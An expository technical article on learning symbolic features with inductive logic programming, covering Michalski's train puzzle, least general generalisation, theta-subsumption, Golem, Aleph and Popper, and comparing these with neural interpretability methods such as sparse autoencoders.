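# Symbolic feature extraction: learning readable features with logic

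## What a symbolic feature is

Symbolic feature extraction is a form of machine learning in which a program learns features as logical expressions. A feature is a property of an input that helps a learner distinguish inputs. It is symbolic if it is defined by a logical expression over named properties and relations, so that it is either true or false of each input. For example, "has a car that is short and closed" is a symbolic feature of a toy train.

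Most of the methods come from inductive logic programming (ILP), the study of how to learn logical rules from examples. In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) trace ILP's roots to proposals from the 1950s and 1960s to use logic in machine intelligence, and date the field to a 1991 paper by Stephen Muggleton. In an early application to drug design, King and colleagues used an ILP system called Golem in 1992 to learn rules from facts about chemical structure for predicting which of two drugs is more active.

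Engineers choose a neural network's training procedure, but its features form during training as patterns of numbers that nobody named in advance. Neural interpretability is the study of what a trained network represents and computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to Hinton's studies in the 1980s, which found units that encoded interpretable properties of the concepts a small network had learned.

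### Features as directions

A representation is the form in which a learner holds its inputs. The simplest is a table with a row for each example and a column for each feature. In a neural network, each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations, and a list of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. The linear representation hypothesis says that features are directions in that space (Lee, Canby and colleagues, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so a single direction seems to stand for gender. How far an input lies along a direction reflects how salient the feature is in that input, although *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language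 Models* (2025) warns against always reading the number as the amount of the feature present.

Whether a feature matches a direction in a network depends on how the researcher describes it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment in which Nanda and co-workers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a direction, on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white pieces were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% in a middle layer. The board was the same, but only the second description matched a direction in the network. Other researchers found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. The weak form, that some are, has plenty of support but is hard to refute.

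The most common tool for finding such directions without naming them beforehand is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), an encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of D is one feature's direction. Training commonly minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z), where the first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary has to be large because a network may store more features than it has neurons, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026)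 calls superposition. The objective doesn't give the features meanings, so a person or another model must look at the inputs on which a coefficient is high and propose a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" for a well-known feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Features as logical expressions

A logical expression, by contrast, starts with the names. The standard example in ILP is a puzzle about trains, which Turney and others trace to Michalski and Larson's *Inductive Inference of VL Decision Rules* (1977). It shows ten drawings of trains, five travelling east and five travelling west, and the task is to find a rule that separates them. One answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car. *SLR* (2025) still uses the puzzle, giving language models written descriptions of trains and asking for the shortest correct rule.

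Turney, in *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming*, prints the data for the first eastbound train. It has four rectangular cars. Car 1 is short and has no roof, cars 2 and 4 are long and have no roof, and car 3 is short with a peaked roof. In logical notation, with t1 for the train and c3 for its third car, the facts that matter are these:

```
has_car(t1, c3).
short(c3).
closed(c3).
```

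Here `short`, `closed` and `has_car` are predicates. A predicate is a named property or relation: `short` applies to one thing, `has_car` to two. A predicate applied to particular things or to variables, or the negation of such an expression, is a literal. By convention small letters stand for particular things and capitals for variables. A clause is an if-then rule made of literals, and the answer to the puzzle is one clause:

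```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), short(C), closed(C).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". The literal on the left is the head, and the literals on the right are the body. The head holds whenever every literal in the body holds. For t1, replacing C with c3 makes the body true, so the clause classifies the train as eastbound. The body alone is the symbolic feature. Turney named this one `short_closed` and gave it the value 1 or 0 for each train.

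Repeating the variable C requires the same car to be both short and closed, which two separate columns cannot express. For a train with a short open car and a long closed car, the columns "has a short car" and "has a closed car" would both hold 1, but the feature is false because no single car is both. Variables can also link several objects in a chain. For a smaller set of four trains, *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) reports that the ILP system Popper found a rule of this kind: the train has a car, the car has a load, and the load is a rectangle.

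Facts such as `short(c3)` are part of the background knowledge, which is everything the user gives the learner besides the examples. Background knowledge may also contain rules. For example, a user could write one clause that makes any car with a peaked roof closed, instead of marking each such car by hand. Most ILP systems also treat anything they cannot derive as false, so the user does not have to state that car 1 is not closed.

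Rules express background knowledge more compactly than tables. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of addition, where one clause defines the relation "A plus B is C" for all natural numbers, while a table would need n³ columns to cover only n numbers. But somebody has to supply the predicates. If no one has defined `closed`, the learner can't use it in a clause. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Inductive logic programming at 30* that reliance on hand-made background knowledge is a common criticism of the field.

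### The learning task

The task in its most common form, which Cropper and Dumančić call learning from entailment, has three inputs: background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. For the trains, E⁺ holds `eastbound(t1)` and the same literal for the four other eastbound trains, and E⁻ holds it for the five westbound ones. The learner must find a hypothesis H, a set of clauses, such that:

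- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺ (H is complete);
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻ (H is consistent).

The sign ⊨ stands for entailment: whenever everything on its left is true, what stands on its right must be true as well.

Cropper and Dumančić apply the test to six candidate rules about four people. Alice and Bob build lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, Alice and Claire enjoy lego, and only Alice is happy. The rule "lego builders are happy" is inconsistent because it entails that Bob is happy as well as Alice. "Estate agents are happy" is incomplete because it does not entail that Alice is happy. Of the six rules, only "lego builders who enjoy lego are happy" is both consistent and complete.

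A hypothesis that only lists the five eastbound trains by name is complete and consistent, but it is useless for classifying an eleventh train. Even rules that do generalise can fit the same data and classify new trains differently. The rule "short and closed" fits all ten trains, but so does the rule that a train is westbound if it has two cars or a car with a corrugated roof, and eastbound otherwise. An ILP system therefore needs other ways to choose between hypotheses. The user first limits which predicates, variables and clause lengths the learner may use, and these limits are called the language bias. The system then chooses among the remaining hypotheses, often taking the shortest, or in some systems one close to the least general generalisation, which is the most specific expression that covers all the given examples. Because real examples contain errors, most systems also accept a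 hypothesis that entails many positive examples and few negative ones.

### Legible and faithful

Cropper and colleagues write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. That claim is about legibility, but a description of a model also needs to be faithful. A feature is legible if a person who reads it can predict when it holds, and faithful if its description matches what the model computes. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw a similar line for SAEs, between a description that predicts a feature's activations and one that identifies a computation the network uses, and they point out that neither implies the other.

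A 1994 competition shows that a description can be legible without being faithful. Donald Michie and colleagues added ten trains to Michalski's ten, labelled all twenty by a secret rule called Theory X, and asked for the shortest program that would reproduce the labels. Here Theory X stands in for the model, and the entries are attempts to describe it. *V-LoL* (2023), a data set for learning logical rules from images, includes a rule of that name: a train is eastbound if it has a short closed car, or a car carrying a triangle somewhere ahead of a car carrying a circle. Turney submitted a program of the same length, in which a train is eastbound if it has a short closed car, or if it has four cars, one of them U-shaped, and carries a circle.

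Anyone can apply Turney's rule to a new train, and it classifies all twenty example trains correctly. On 100 further trains, it agreed with Theory X, the rule behind the labels, 90% of the time, the best result among the seven shortest entries. The shortest entry agreed on 80%, and the other five on between 47 and 52%, which is about chance level. All seven short programs classified the examples correctly, and a reader could not tell from the text alone which of them came close to Theory X.

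It is easy to construct a description that is faithful but not legible. For example, one unit of a network might add up twenty true-or-false inputs, each with its own weight, and fire when the total passes a threshold. The unit computes a logical function, so we can write it as a table that lists the unit's response to each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of inputs. The table describes the unit exactly and in purely logical terms, but nobody could use it to predict the unit's behaviour without looking up the row.

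Learned programs can also be hard to read, though on a smaller scale. Cropper and Dumančić show one that decodes a simple letter-shift cipher and concede that it is correct but "long and difficult to read". A second version is much shorter because it uses a ready-made predicate for applying an operation to every letter. The readability of a symbolic feature therefore depends on its length and the predicates available, not only on the use of logic.

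### Replacing a network and describing one

A person who wants readable features may want to learn a readable model and use it in place of a network, or to keep the network and write a readable description of what it does. Lamsiyah and colleagues divide SAE research in the same way, into projects that build an interpretable system for a task and projects that explain a source model without changing it. The ILP task can serve either aim, depending on the source of the labels. If the trains are sorted into E⁺ and E⁻ by their true directions, the learner produces a classifier of trains, but if they are sorted by a network's answers, including its mistakes, the learner produces a description of the network.

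Anyone who wants to replace a network with rules has to show that the rules predict well compared with the network on inputs outside the training set, and that the people who will rely on the rules can read them. Faithfulness needs little separate evidence, because the clauses are the model. `short_closed` is true of a train exactly when the expression holds, and the program uses nothing else. The exception is how the predicates get their values. If an image classifier decides whether `short(c3)` is true, the clause describes exactly what happens after that decision but doesn't explain how the classifier made it.

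The first test of a description is whether it agrees with the network on inputs that were not used to write it. Its accuracy on the task does not matter, because a good description of a faulty network reproduces the network's faults. For labels of SAE features, Lamsiyah and colleagues rank a few selected examples as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen positive and negative cases as better, and tests on near misses that the label should exclude as better still.

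Agreement of this kind does not show how the network reaches its answers, because two different computations can give the same output on every test input. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers change the feature inside the network and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. But an edit can produce the predicted change even if the network does not normally use the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and co-workers, who edited activations along a direction with two components. The first component tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the second affected the output but was normally dormant. The edit carried a signal from the first to the second, changing the network's answer through a route that the network had not used before the intervention.

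An edit can also miss a feature that the network uses. If the network computes the same thing along two paths, removing the feature from one of them may change nothing. Showing that a rule describes a network's own computation therefore requires testing alternative pathways as well as making a successful edit. A rule that replaces the network doesn't need these tests, because it doesn't have to match the workings of another system.

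## Generalising examples into a logical feature

A simple way to learn a symbolic feature is to take two examples with the same label, write down the known facts about each, and keep what they share. Plotkin (1970), in *A Note on Inductive Generalization*, explains the idea with two pieces of iron. Someone heats one piece to 419°C and it melts, then heats another to 419°C and it melts too, and concludes that any piece of iron heated to 419°C melts. A variable replaces the names of the two pieces because they differ, while "iron" and "419" stay because they are the same in both observations. (Iron really melts at over 1,500°C, but the method takes its facts as given.)

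The result is the least general generalisation, or lgg. Computer scientists call the operation that produces it anti-unification because it is the opposite of unification. Theorem provers use unification to make two expressions identical by filling in their variables.

### Generalising two terms

A term is a constant such as `c1`, a variable, or a function symbol applied to other terms, such as f(a, b). A substitution replaces variables with terms, and one term is more general than another if some substitution turns it into the other. Plotkin's algorithm finds the lgg of two terms, or of two literals with the same predicate, as follows:

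1. Look for a place where the two expressions hold different terms that begin with different symbols, or of which at least one is a variable.
2. If there is no such place, stop. The two expressions are now identical, and they are the lgg.
3. Otherwise, choose a new variable and write it in both expressions wherever that same pair of terms occurs in matching places.
4. Record which term the variable replaced in each expression, and return to step 1.

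*Anti-unification and Generalization*, a survey by Cerna and Kutsia (2023), gives the example of f(a, g(a, b)) and f(c, g(c, d)). The algorithm first writes X in both places where the first expression has a and the second has c. It then writes Y where the first has b and the second has d, which gives f(X, g(X, Y)). If f is addition and g is multiplication, 2 + 2×3 and 5 + 5×7 become X + X×Y in the same way.

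Using a new variable at every place would give f(X, g(Z, Y)), which also covers both inputs but no longer shows that the same number occurs twice. Step 3 preserves these repetitions, and features like "has a car that is short and closed" depend on them.

Plotkin proves that the procedure ends, because each replacement reduces the number of places where the expressions differ. The procedure also never generalises too far, because any expression that covers the original pair still covers the pair after a replacement. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), on building programs that respond continuously to inputs, still uses the algorithm, but in the opposite direction. This version starts with a single variable, moves shared symbols into the expression one by one, and merges variables that stand for the same pair of terms.

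### Generalising two clauses

A clause is a set of literals. "A if B and C" means the same as "A, or not B, or not C", so the head is a positive literal and the body literals are negative. Two literals are compatible if they have the same predicate and the same sign. To generalise two clauses, the learner pairs each literal of one with every compatible literal of the other and computes the lgg of each pair. It always uses the same variable for the same pair of terms. It then collects the results in one clause and removes any redundant literals.

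Take two eastbound trains, simpler than Michalski's. Train t1 has one car, c1, which is short and closed. Train t2 has a short closed car, d1, and a long open car, d2. With the facts about each train as the body, the two clauses are:

```
eastbound(t1) :- has_car(t1, c1), short(c1), closed(c1).
eastbound(t2) :- has_car(t2, d1), short(d1), closed(d1),
                 has_car(t2, d2), long(d2), open(d2).
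```

The bodies have three and six literals, which makes 18 pairs, but only four of these are compatible. Together with the heads they give:

| Literal for t1 | Literal for t2 | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| `eastbound(t1)` | `eastbound(t2)` | `eastbound(X)` |
| `has_car(t1, c1)` | `has_car(t2, d1)` | `has_car(X, Y)` |
| `short(c1)` | `short(d1)` | `short(Y)` |
| `closed(c1)` | `closed(d1)` | `closed(Y)` |
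| `has_car(t1, c1)` | `has_car(t2, d2)` | `has_car(X, Z)` |

X stands for the pair t1 and t2, Y for c1 and d1, and Z for c1 and d2. The literals `long(d2)` and `open(d2)` have no partner and disappear. The clause before reduction is therefore:

```
eastbound(X) :- has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y), has_car(X, Z).
```

The last literal only requires the train to have some car, which `has_car(X, Y)` already guarantees. Plotkin's reduction algorithm detects this mechanically. It looks for a literal L and a substitution that maps the whole clause into the clause without L. Here the substitution replaces Z with Y, which turns `has_car(X, Z)` into a copy of `has_car(X, Y)`. No substitution removes `short(Y)` or `closed(Y)`, so the algorithm stops with the familiar rule:

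```
eastbound(X) :- has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y).
```

Cropper and Dumančić give a similar example with two drawings, one of a triangle and a circle and one of a single triangle. Both triangles point down. They again remove a redundant literal for "contains something", which leaves "the drawing contains a triangle pointing down".

### Theta-subsumption

A "least general generalisation" is defined relative to an order on clauses. Plotkin's order is theta-subsumption. Clause C theta-subsumes clause D if there is a substitution θ such that Cθ ⊆ D, where both clauses are sets of literals. For example, the learned rule theta-subsumes the clause for t2 because replacing X with t2 and Y with d1 turns the rule into a subset of that clause.

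If C theta-subsumes D, then C implies D, but the reverse does not always hold. Plotkin considered ordering clauses by implication but chose subsumption because its theory was more manageable. He did not know whether any procedure could always decide if one clause implies another, and logicians later proved that none can.

The difference matters for recursive rules, whose bodies use the same predicate as their heads. Write s(X) for the number after X, and suppose the examples are the clauses `reachable(s(s(a))) :- reachable(a)` and `reachable(s(b)) :- reachable(b)`. A natural explanation is `reachable(s(X)) :- reachable(X)`, which yields the first clause when applied twice. But this rule does not theta-subsume that clause, because no single substitution turns the rule into the clause. The lgg is instead `reachable(s(Y)) :- reachable(X)`, which makes the successor of every number reachable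 if any number is. This over-generalisation is one reason why learners that rely on the lgg handle recursion badly.

Clauses that theta-subsume each other, such as the train clauses before and after reduction, count as equivalent. Plotkin shows that the order then forms a lattice, so any two clauses have a closest common generalisation, which is their lgg, and a closest common specialisation. The specialisation contains all the literals of both clauses, with the variables renamed so that the clauses share none.

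The lattice has infinitely long paths. One starts with a clause saying that X₀ is next to X₁, then adds that X₁ is next to X₂, then that X₂ is next to X₃, and so on. Each clause is strictly more specific than the one before, yet all are more general than "X is next to itself". Plotkin also reports infinite paths towards greater generality. A learner that moves through the lattice in small steps may therefore never finish, unless the language bias limits the length of its clauses.

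The order also makes the lgg a test of whether a single clause can separate the examples. Any clause that theta-subsumes both example clauses also theta-subsumes their lgg. So if the lgg of two eastbound trains covers a westbound train, so does every other clause that covers both eastbound trains. The learner then needs more than one clause, or new predicates.

### When there is no single best generalisation

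So far, two terms have counted as equal only if they are written in the same way. But a user may know that different expressions mean the same thing. For example, the order of a train's loads may not matter. Anti-unification modulo a theory represents this knowledge as equations. For each input, replacing the variables in a generalisation then only has to give a term that is equal to the input under those equations, even if the two are written differently.

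Suppose one train carries triangle + triangle + circle and another carries circle + circle + triangle, where neither order nor grouping matters. One generalisation is X + X + Y, two loads of one shape and one further load. Another is X + triangle + circle, a triangle, a circle and one further load. Both cover the two trains, and neither is more general than the other, so there is no unique best answer. The example is Cerna and Kutsia's, with shapes in place of letters. They classify generalisation problems by how many best generalisations there can be:

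| Type | Best generalisations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary | Always exactly one | Terms compared as written; clauses under theta-subsumption |
| Finitary | Always finitely many, sometimes more than one | An operation for which order and grouping do not matter |
| Infinitary | Sometimes infinitely many | An operation h for which h(x, x) = x |
| Nullary | Sometimes no minimal set exists | Two operations that each have a neutral element, as 0 is for addition |

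The infinitary case arises because the equation lets the learner build new generalisations from old ones. One generalisation of h(a, b) and h(b, a) is h(h(X, b), h(a, Y)). With X = a and Y = b it becomes h(h(a, b), h(a, b)), which equals h(a, b), and with X = b and Y = a it reduces to h(b, a). Another is h(h(X, a), h(b, Y)), which works with the same values. Joining the two with h gives a third, since both halves reduce to the same term under each substitution, and this can be repeated without end.

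Higher-order anti-unification allows variables to stand for functions, and a set of examples may then have no least general generalisation. For example, one function might take x and y and return f(x), while another takes x and y and returns f(y). Both are instances of f(G(x, y)), where the variable G stands for a function that returns one of its arguments. The learner can replace G(x, y) with G(G(x, y), G(x, y)), which still covers both functions because picking the same argument twice gives the same result. The new expression is more specific, and the learner can repeat the replacement forever, so it never reaches a least general expression.

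Restricting the form of the answer restores uniqueness. Cerna and Kutsia describe variants that keep as much as possible of the outer structure the inputs share and forbid function variables inside other function variables. These variants are unitary, and computing the answer takes time proportional to the size of the input in some and to its cube in the others. In *Nominal Anti-Unification*, Baumgartner, Kutsia and colleagues (2015) show that languages with bound variables, such as the x in "for every x", have no lgg in general, but have exactly one, up to renaming, if the generalisation may use only a finite set of names. *Generalization Problems with Atom-Variables in Languages with Binders and Equational Theories* (2025) extends this work to operations for which order or grouping does not matter.

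Machine-checked proofs cover little of this theory. According to *Anti-Unification Completeness Analysis in PVS* (2026), researchers had previously formalised only the basic anti-unification algorithm, which compares terms as written. They used the proof assistant PVS to verify that the algorithm terminates and that its output is a generalisation.

### Examples with too little in common

Uniqueness does not make the lgg a good rule. Suppose a third eastbound train, t3, has a single car that is long and open. Generalising the rule learned from t1 and t2 to cover t3 leaves only the literals that have a partner:

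```
eastbound(X) :- has_car(X, Y).
```

Every train has a car, so the rule classifies all trains as eastbound. The rule may be this general because trains are eastbound for more than one reason, as under Theory X, the secret rule of the 1994 competition. A single clause can't express "or", so the lgg of two trains that are eastbound for different reasons keeps only what they happen to share, which may be trivial.

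Alternatively, t3 may be a westbound train with the wrong label. The lgg is the same in both cases, so the learner cannot use it to determine which explanation is right. Adding correct examples does not undo the error, because each one either leaves the clause unchanged or makes it more general. An error among the negative examples is just as harmful. If someone wrongly labels a train with a short closed car as westbound, the correct rule entails a negative example, and a learner that requires consistency must reject the rule.

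The risk grows quickly with the number of examples. If 5% of labels are wrong, independently of one another, a set of ten positive examples has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and a set of fifty has about a 92% chance. A learner that computes one lgg from all its positive examples will therefore usually fail on real data. Later systems handle mislabelled examples with methods such as accepting some errors in exchange for a shorter rule.

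The lgg can also be too specific, because it keeps coincidences along with the real pattern. Plotkin gives the example of a game on a board with two squares. One winning position has a cross in the first square and a nought in the second, and another has crosses in both. Under their lgg, a position is a win if the first square holds a cross and the second holds something. Plotkin calls this "fairly reasonable" on the evidence, but two examples are not enough to tell whether the second square matters.

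### Generalising relative to background knowledge

In the trains example, the facts in each body were chosen by hand. The relative least general generalisation, or rlgg, uses the background knowledge B instead. Cropper and Dumančić define it, for a B that consists of facts, as:

rlgg(e₁, e₂) = lgg(e₁ :- B, e₂ :- B)

The learner makes each example the head of a clause whose body is all of B, then generalises the two clauses as before.

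Background knowledge can reveal similarities that are not explicit in the raw facts. Suppose the data record that c1 has a peaked roof and d1 a flat one, but not that both cars are closed. The plain lgg drops the roofs because their predicates differ, and keeps only "has a short car". If B also contains rules stating that any car with a peaked or flat roof is closed, the learner can first derive `closed(c1)` and `closed(d1)`, and the rlgg then becomes "has a short, closed car".

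The resulting clauses can become extremely long, because pairing combines every fact about a predicate in one body with every fact about it in the other. If each body has b facts about a predicate, two examples give up to b² literals and k examples give up to bᵏ. With 20 facts and three examples, the body can reach 8,000 literals for that one predicate. *Inverse Entailment and Progol* (Muggleton, 1995) gives the worst case over all predicates as (n + 1)ᵐ literals for n facts and m examples. Even small problems have a large n, because B describes all the trains and not only the two being compared. Ten trains with three cars each have 30 `has_car` facts, which give up to 900 literals for a single pair of examples.

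Most of these literals may be redundant, but finding out which ones requires many subsumption tests. Plotkin saw this as the main computational weakness of his method. Two clauses with nine literals each, all with the same predicate, have an lgg of 81 literals before reduction, and the learner must then check whether a clause of 81 literals subsumes one of 80.

Plotkin proved in his doctoral thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference* (1971), that two clauses always have an lgg when there is no background knowledge. But Muggleton points out that there may be no finite rlgg if B can contain arbitrary rules. For example, a rule that derives a new fact from each earlier one can supply infinitely many facts for the body.

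### Golem

*Efficient Induction of Logic Programs* (Muggleton and Feng, 1990) introduced Golem, the system that King and colleagues later used for drug design. Golem made the rlgg practical by restricting both the facts and the clauses. It replaces the rules in the background knowledge with the facts that follow from them in a limited number of steps, so every clause body is finite.

Golem also avoids generalising all the positive examples at once. As *Schema Independent Relational Learning* (2015) describes it, Golem picks a random sample of positive examples, computes the rlgg of every pair in the sample, and looks for a clause that covers many positive and few negative examples. It then greedily adds further examples to the generalisation one at a time. To learn a concept with several clauses, it generalises different groups of positive examples separately. Starting from pairs also limits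 the harm from wrong labels, because if 5% of labels are wrong, about 90% of random pairs contain no error.

Golem keeps clauses short by accepting only determinate literals. A literal is determinate if, once its earlier variables have values, at most one value fits each new variable. For example, `has_car(T, C)` is not determinate because a train can have several cars, but a literal that links each car to the next one is, because only one car comes next. In a clause made of such links, the learner compares the first car of one train only with the first car of the other. Golem also limits the length of a chain of links and the number of variables in each link. With both limits fixed, clause length no longer grows exponentially with the number of examples.

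The restriction rules out `has_car`, the most natural way to describe a train. Without it, Muggleton, Santos and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2009), in *Towards a system based on asymmetric relative minimal generalisation*, ran Golem's method on two of Michalski's eastbound trains and got a clause with 16 body literals about three cars in a row. One car is short and open, has two wheels and carries a triangle, and another is short and closed. The clause contains the pattern that matters, but also the position of the car and many accidental details about its neighbours. A reader could apply this rule to a new train but would have trouble seeing which part of it matters.

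The restriction excluded whole data sets in chemistry. The drug data from 1992 were determinate, but descriptions of a molecule's atoms and bonds are not, because an atom usually has several bonds. Muggleton and colleagues list three later data sets, on toxicity, cancer and Alzheimer's drugs, to which Golem could not be applied for this reason.

Their alternative, which they planned to build into a successor called ProGolem, starts with the most specific clause that the language bias allows for a single example. The learner tries to match this clause to a second example, literal by literal. When the match fails at a literal, the learner deletes that literal and any others that no longer connect to the head, then tries again. The clause can only get shorter, so determinacy is unnecessary. In tests on four drug and toxicity data sets, as the learner took in more examples, clause length fell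 roughly exponentially and the clause covered a larger share of the positive examples.

However, the result depends on the order of the examples. On the same two trains, one order gave a clause in which a single car is both closed and short. The opposite order gave a clause that requires a closed car and some short cars but does not require the closed car to be short, so it lost the link that the correct rule depends on. Plotkin's lgg keeps any such link that both examples share, because it keeps every compatible pair, which is also why it is so long.

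Cropper and Dumančić say that bottom-up methods, which start from examples, are typically very fast, but they repeat Ivan Bratko's criticism that these methods tend to produce unnecessarily long hypotheses with many clauses. Top-down methods, which start with a general clause and add literals, find short hypotheses more easily. Muggleton and colleagues expected bottom-up methods to suit inherently long targets, such as a single clause describing an entire digital circuit, because a search that favours simplicity would take too long to reach them.

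## Searching for features and turning them into data columns

A learner can generate candidate clauses, test each one on the examples and keep the best, instead of merging examples. The candidates can be short, which avoids the long clauses that merging produces. But this approach requires a definition of which clauses are allowed and a way to avoid testing them all.

Four small trains can illustrate this. Trains t1 and t2 are the eastbound pair from the lgg example. Train t1 has one short closed car, and t2 has a short closed car and a long open car. Trains w1 and w2 are westbound. Train w1 has a short open car and a long closed car, and w2 has one long open car.

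### Declaring which clauses are allowed

The most popular way to define the language is with mode declarations, which Muggleton introduced along with his system Progol. A set for the trains could look like this:

```
modeh(1, eastbound(+train)).
modeb(*, has_car(+train, -car)).
modeb(1, short(+car)).
modeb(1, long(+car)).
modeb(1, closed(+car)).
modeb(1, open(+car)).
```

A `modeh` line describes a literal that may appear in the head, and a `modeb` line describes one that may appear in the body. `train` and `car` are types. A plus sign marks an input, which must be a variable that already occurs in the clause, and a minus sign marks an output, which may be a new variable. A # sign (not used here) marks a place for a constant, such as a particular number. The first argument, the recall, limits how often the learner may use the declaration, and * means no limit. Cropper and Dumančić suggest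 a recall of two for `parent`, because a person has at most two parents, and four for `grandparent`.

These declarations forbid `short(T)` because T is a train and `short` applies to cars. They also forbid a body that begins with `short(C)`, because nothing has introduced C yet. Suppose clauses may contain only the variables T and C and at most three body literals. Without types and directions, there are 12 possible literals, which combine into 298 bodies. Types and directions reduce these to 11: `has_car(T, C)` alone, with one of the four car properties, or with two of them.

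### The bottom clause

Real data sets have far more predicates than this, and most of them are irrelevant to any one example. Progol therefore picks a positive example and uses it to decide which literals are worth trying. It builds the example's bottom clause, the most specific clause in the language that explains the example. For t2, it writes `eastbound(X)` as the head, adds the two `has_car` facts about t2, and then adds every permitted fact about the two cars, replacing each name with a variable:

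```
eastbound(X) :- has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y),
                has_car(X, Z), long(Z), open(Z).
```

This clause is too specific to be a good rule, but subsets of its literals can form better ones. Its body has six literals and so 64 subsets, of which 25 obey the mode declarations. Adding a hundred properties that t2's cars lack to the background knowledge would not change either count.

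The search then runs from general to specific. Aleph, a widely used system similar to Progol, starts with the clause that every train is eastbound and adds literals from the bottom clause, trying shorter clauses before longer ones. Its default score is the number of positive examples a clause covers minus the number of negative ones. On the four trains, "every train is eastbound" scores 2 − 2 = 0, "has a long car" scores 1 − 2 = −1, "has a short car" scores 2 − 1 = 1, and "has a short closed car" scores 2 − 0 = 2. Aleph adds the best clause to its hypothesis, removes the positive examples that the clause covers, and starts again from one of the remaining positive examples.

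Because Aleph learns one clause at a time, it can't guarantee that the whole set of clauses is as small as possible, and it struggles with recursive rules. Learners that keep a literal only if it immediately improves the score would reject `has_car(T, C)`, because every train has a car and the literal separates nothing. But a clause needs that literal before it can test any property of a car. Cropper and Dumančić describe this weakness in TILDE, a system that learns decision trees with logical tests. The user has to tell TILDE which literals are useful only together, so that it adds them in one step.

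### Learning from failed clauses

Aleph uses a failed clause only to compute a score. Popper, which Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, also uses the failure to rule out other clauses. It repeats three steps:

1. **Generate.** A constraint solver proposes a hypothesis that satisfies all the constraints so far, starting with the smallest.
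2. **Test.** Popper runs the hypothesis on the examples in Prolog, a logic programming language. If it is complete and consistent, Popper returns it and stops.
3. **Constrain.** If the hypothesis misses a positive example, Popper rules out all its specialisations, because they would miss that example too. If it covers a negative example, Popper rules out all its generalisations, because they would cover that example too.

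Popper uses theta-subsumption to decide which hypotheses are more general or more specific. Suppose it tests this clause on the four trains:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), long(C).
```

The clause misses t1, which has no long car, and it wrongly covers w1 and w2. It therefore fails in both ways and rules out hypotheses on both sides:

| Hypothesis | Why Popper need not test it |
|---|---|
| "has a car that is long and short" | More specific, so it still misses t1 |
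| "has a car that is long and closed" | More specific, so it still misses t1 |
| "has a car that is long and open" | More specific, so it still misses t1 |
| "has a car" | More general, so it still covers w1 and w2 |
| The failed clause together with any second clause | More general, so it still covers w1 and w2 |

The constraints apply to whole hypotheses, so "has a long open car" cannot be the only clause in a hypothesis, but it can appear alongside another clause that covers t1.

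In the language of 11 bodies, Popper would first test "has a car", which covers the westbound trains, and then the four bodies with one property. "Short" and "closed" are too general, so their specialisations remain candidates. "Long" and "open" do not cover t1, so Popper rules out their specialisations, which are five of the six bodies with two properties. Only "short and closed" is left, and it succeeds on the sixth test. Cropper and Morel give a similar example with eight candidate programs for finding the last element of a list. The first two failures each rule out two other candidates, and the third program tested is correct.

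Small hypotheses rule out the most when they fail, which is one reason Popper tests them first. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) extends this by finding the part of a failed program that causes the failure. For example, if "has a long car and a short car" misses t1, the condition "has a long car" is enough to explain why. The search can then rule out every clause that contains that condition, not just longer versions of the original clause.

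Unlike Aleph, Popper searches over whole programs, so it can learn recursive rules and, if the language contains a solution, always returns one with the fewest literals. But the original version depends on correct labels, as does any learner that requires consistency.

### Turning clause bodies into columns

A learner doesn't have to combine its clauses into a logic program. Propositionalisation turns each clause body into a column of a table, with a 1 for every example in which the body is true and a 0 for the others. Any method that learns from tables can then use the columns. For the four trains, four of the bodies give:

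| Train | Has a short car | Has a closed car | Has a long car | Has a short closed car | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | East |
| t2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | East |
| w1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | West |
| w2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | West |

The first three columns are identical for t2 and w1, so no classifier could separate them without the fourth. The logical search has to supply that column because the table no longer records individual cars.

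A perceptron is one of the simplest classifiers that can use the table. It gives each column a weight, adds up the weights of the columns that hold 1 together with a constant, and predicts "east" if the total is above zero. All the weights and the constant start at zero. After each mistake, the perceptron adds the row to the weights and 1 to the constant if the train was eastbound, or subtracts them if it was westbound. Going through the table from top to bottom, it makes two mistakes in the first pass, two in the second and none in the third. The result is:

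total = 2 × (has a short closed car) − 1 × (has a long car)

The total is above zero exactly when the train has a short closed car, so the perceptron computes the same thing as the clause. The weight for long cars never changes the answer, but a reader has to do arithmetic to see that. A decision tree would be easier to read here, since it could use the last column alone.

*Propositionalization and Embeddings* (2020) distinguishes a single complex relational feature from a body that contains two separate ones. For example, "has a short car and a closed car" is two features if the two may be different cars, because its halves share only the train. The table needs a column for each half, which the classifier can then combine.

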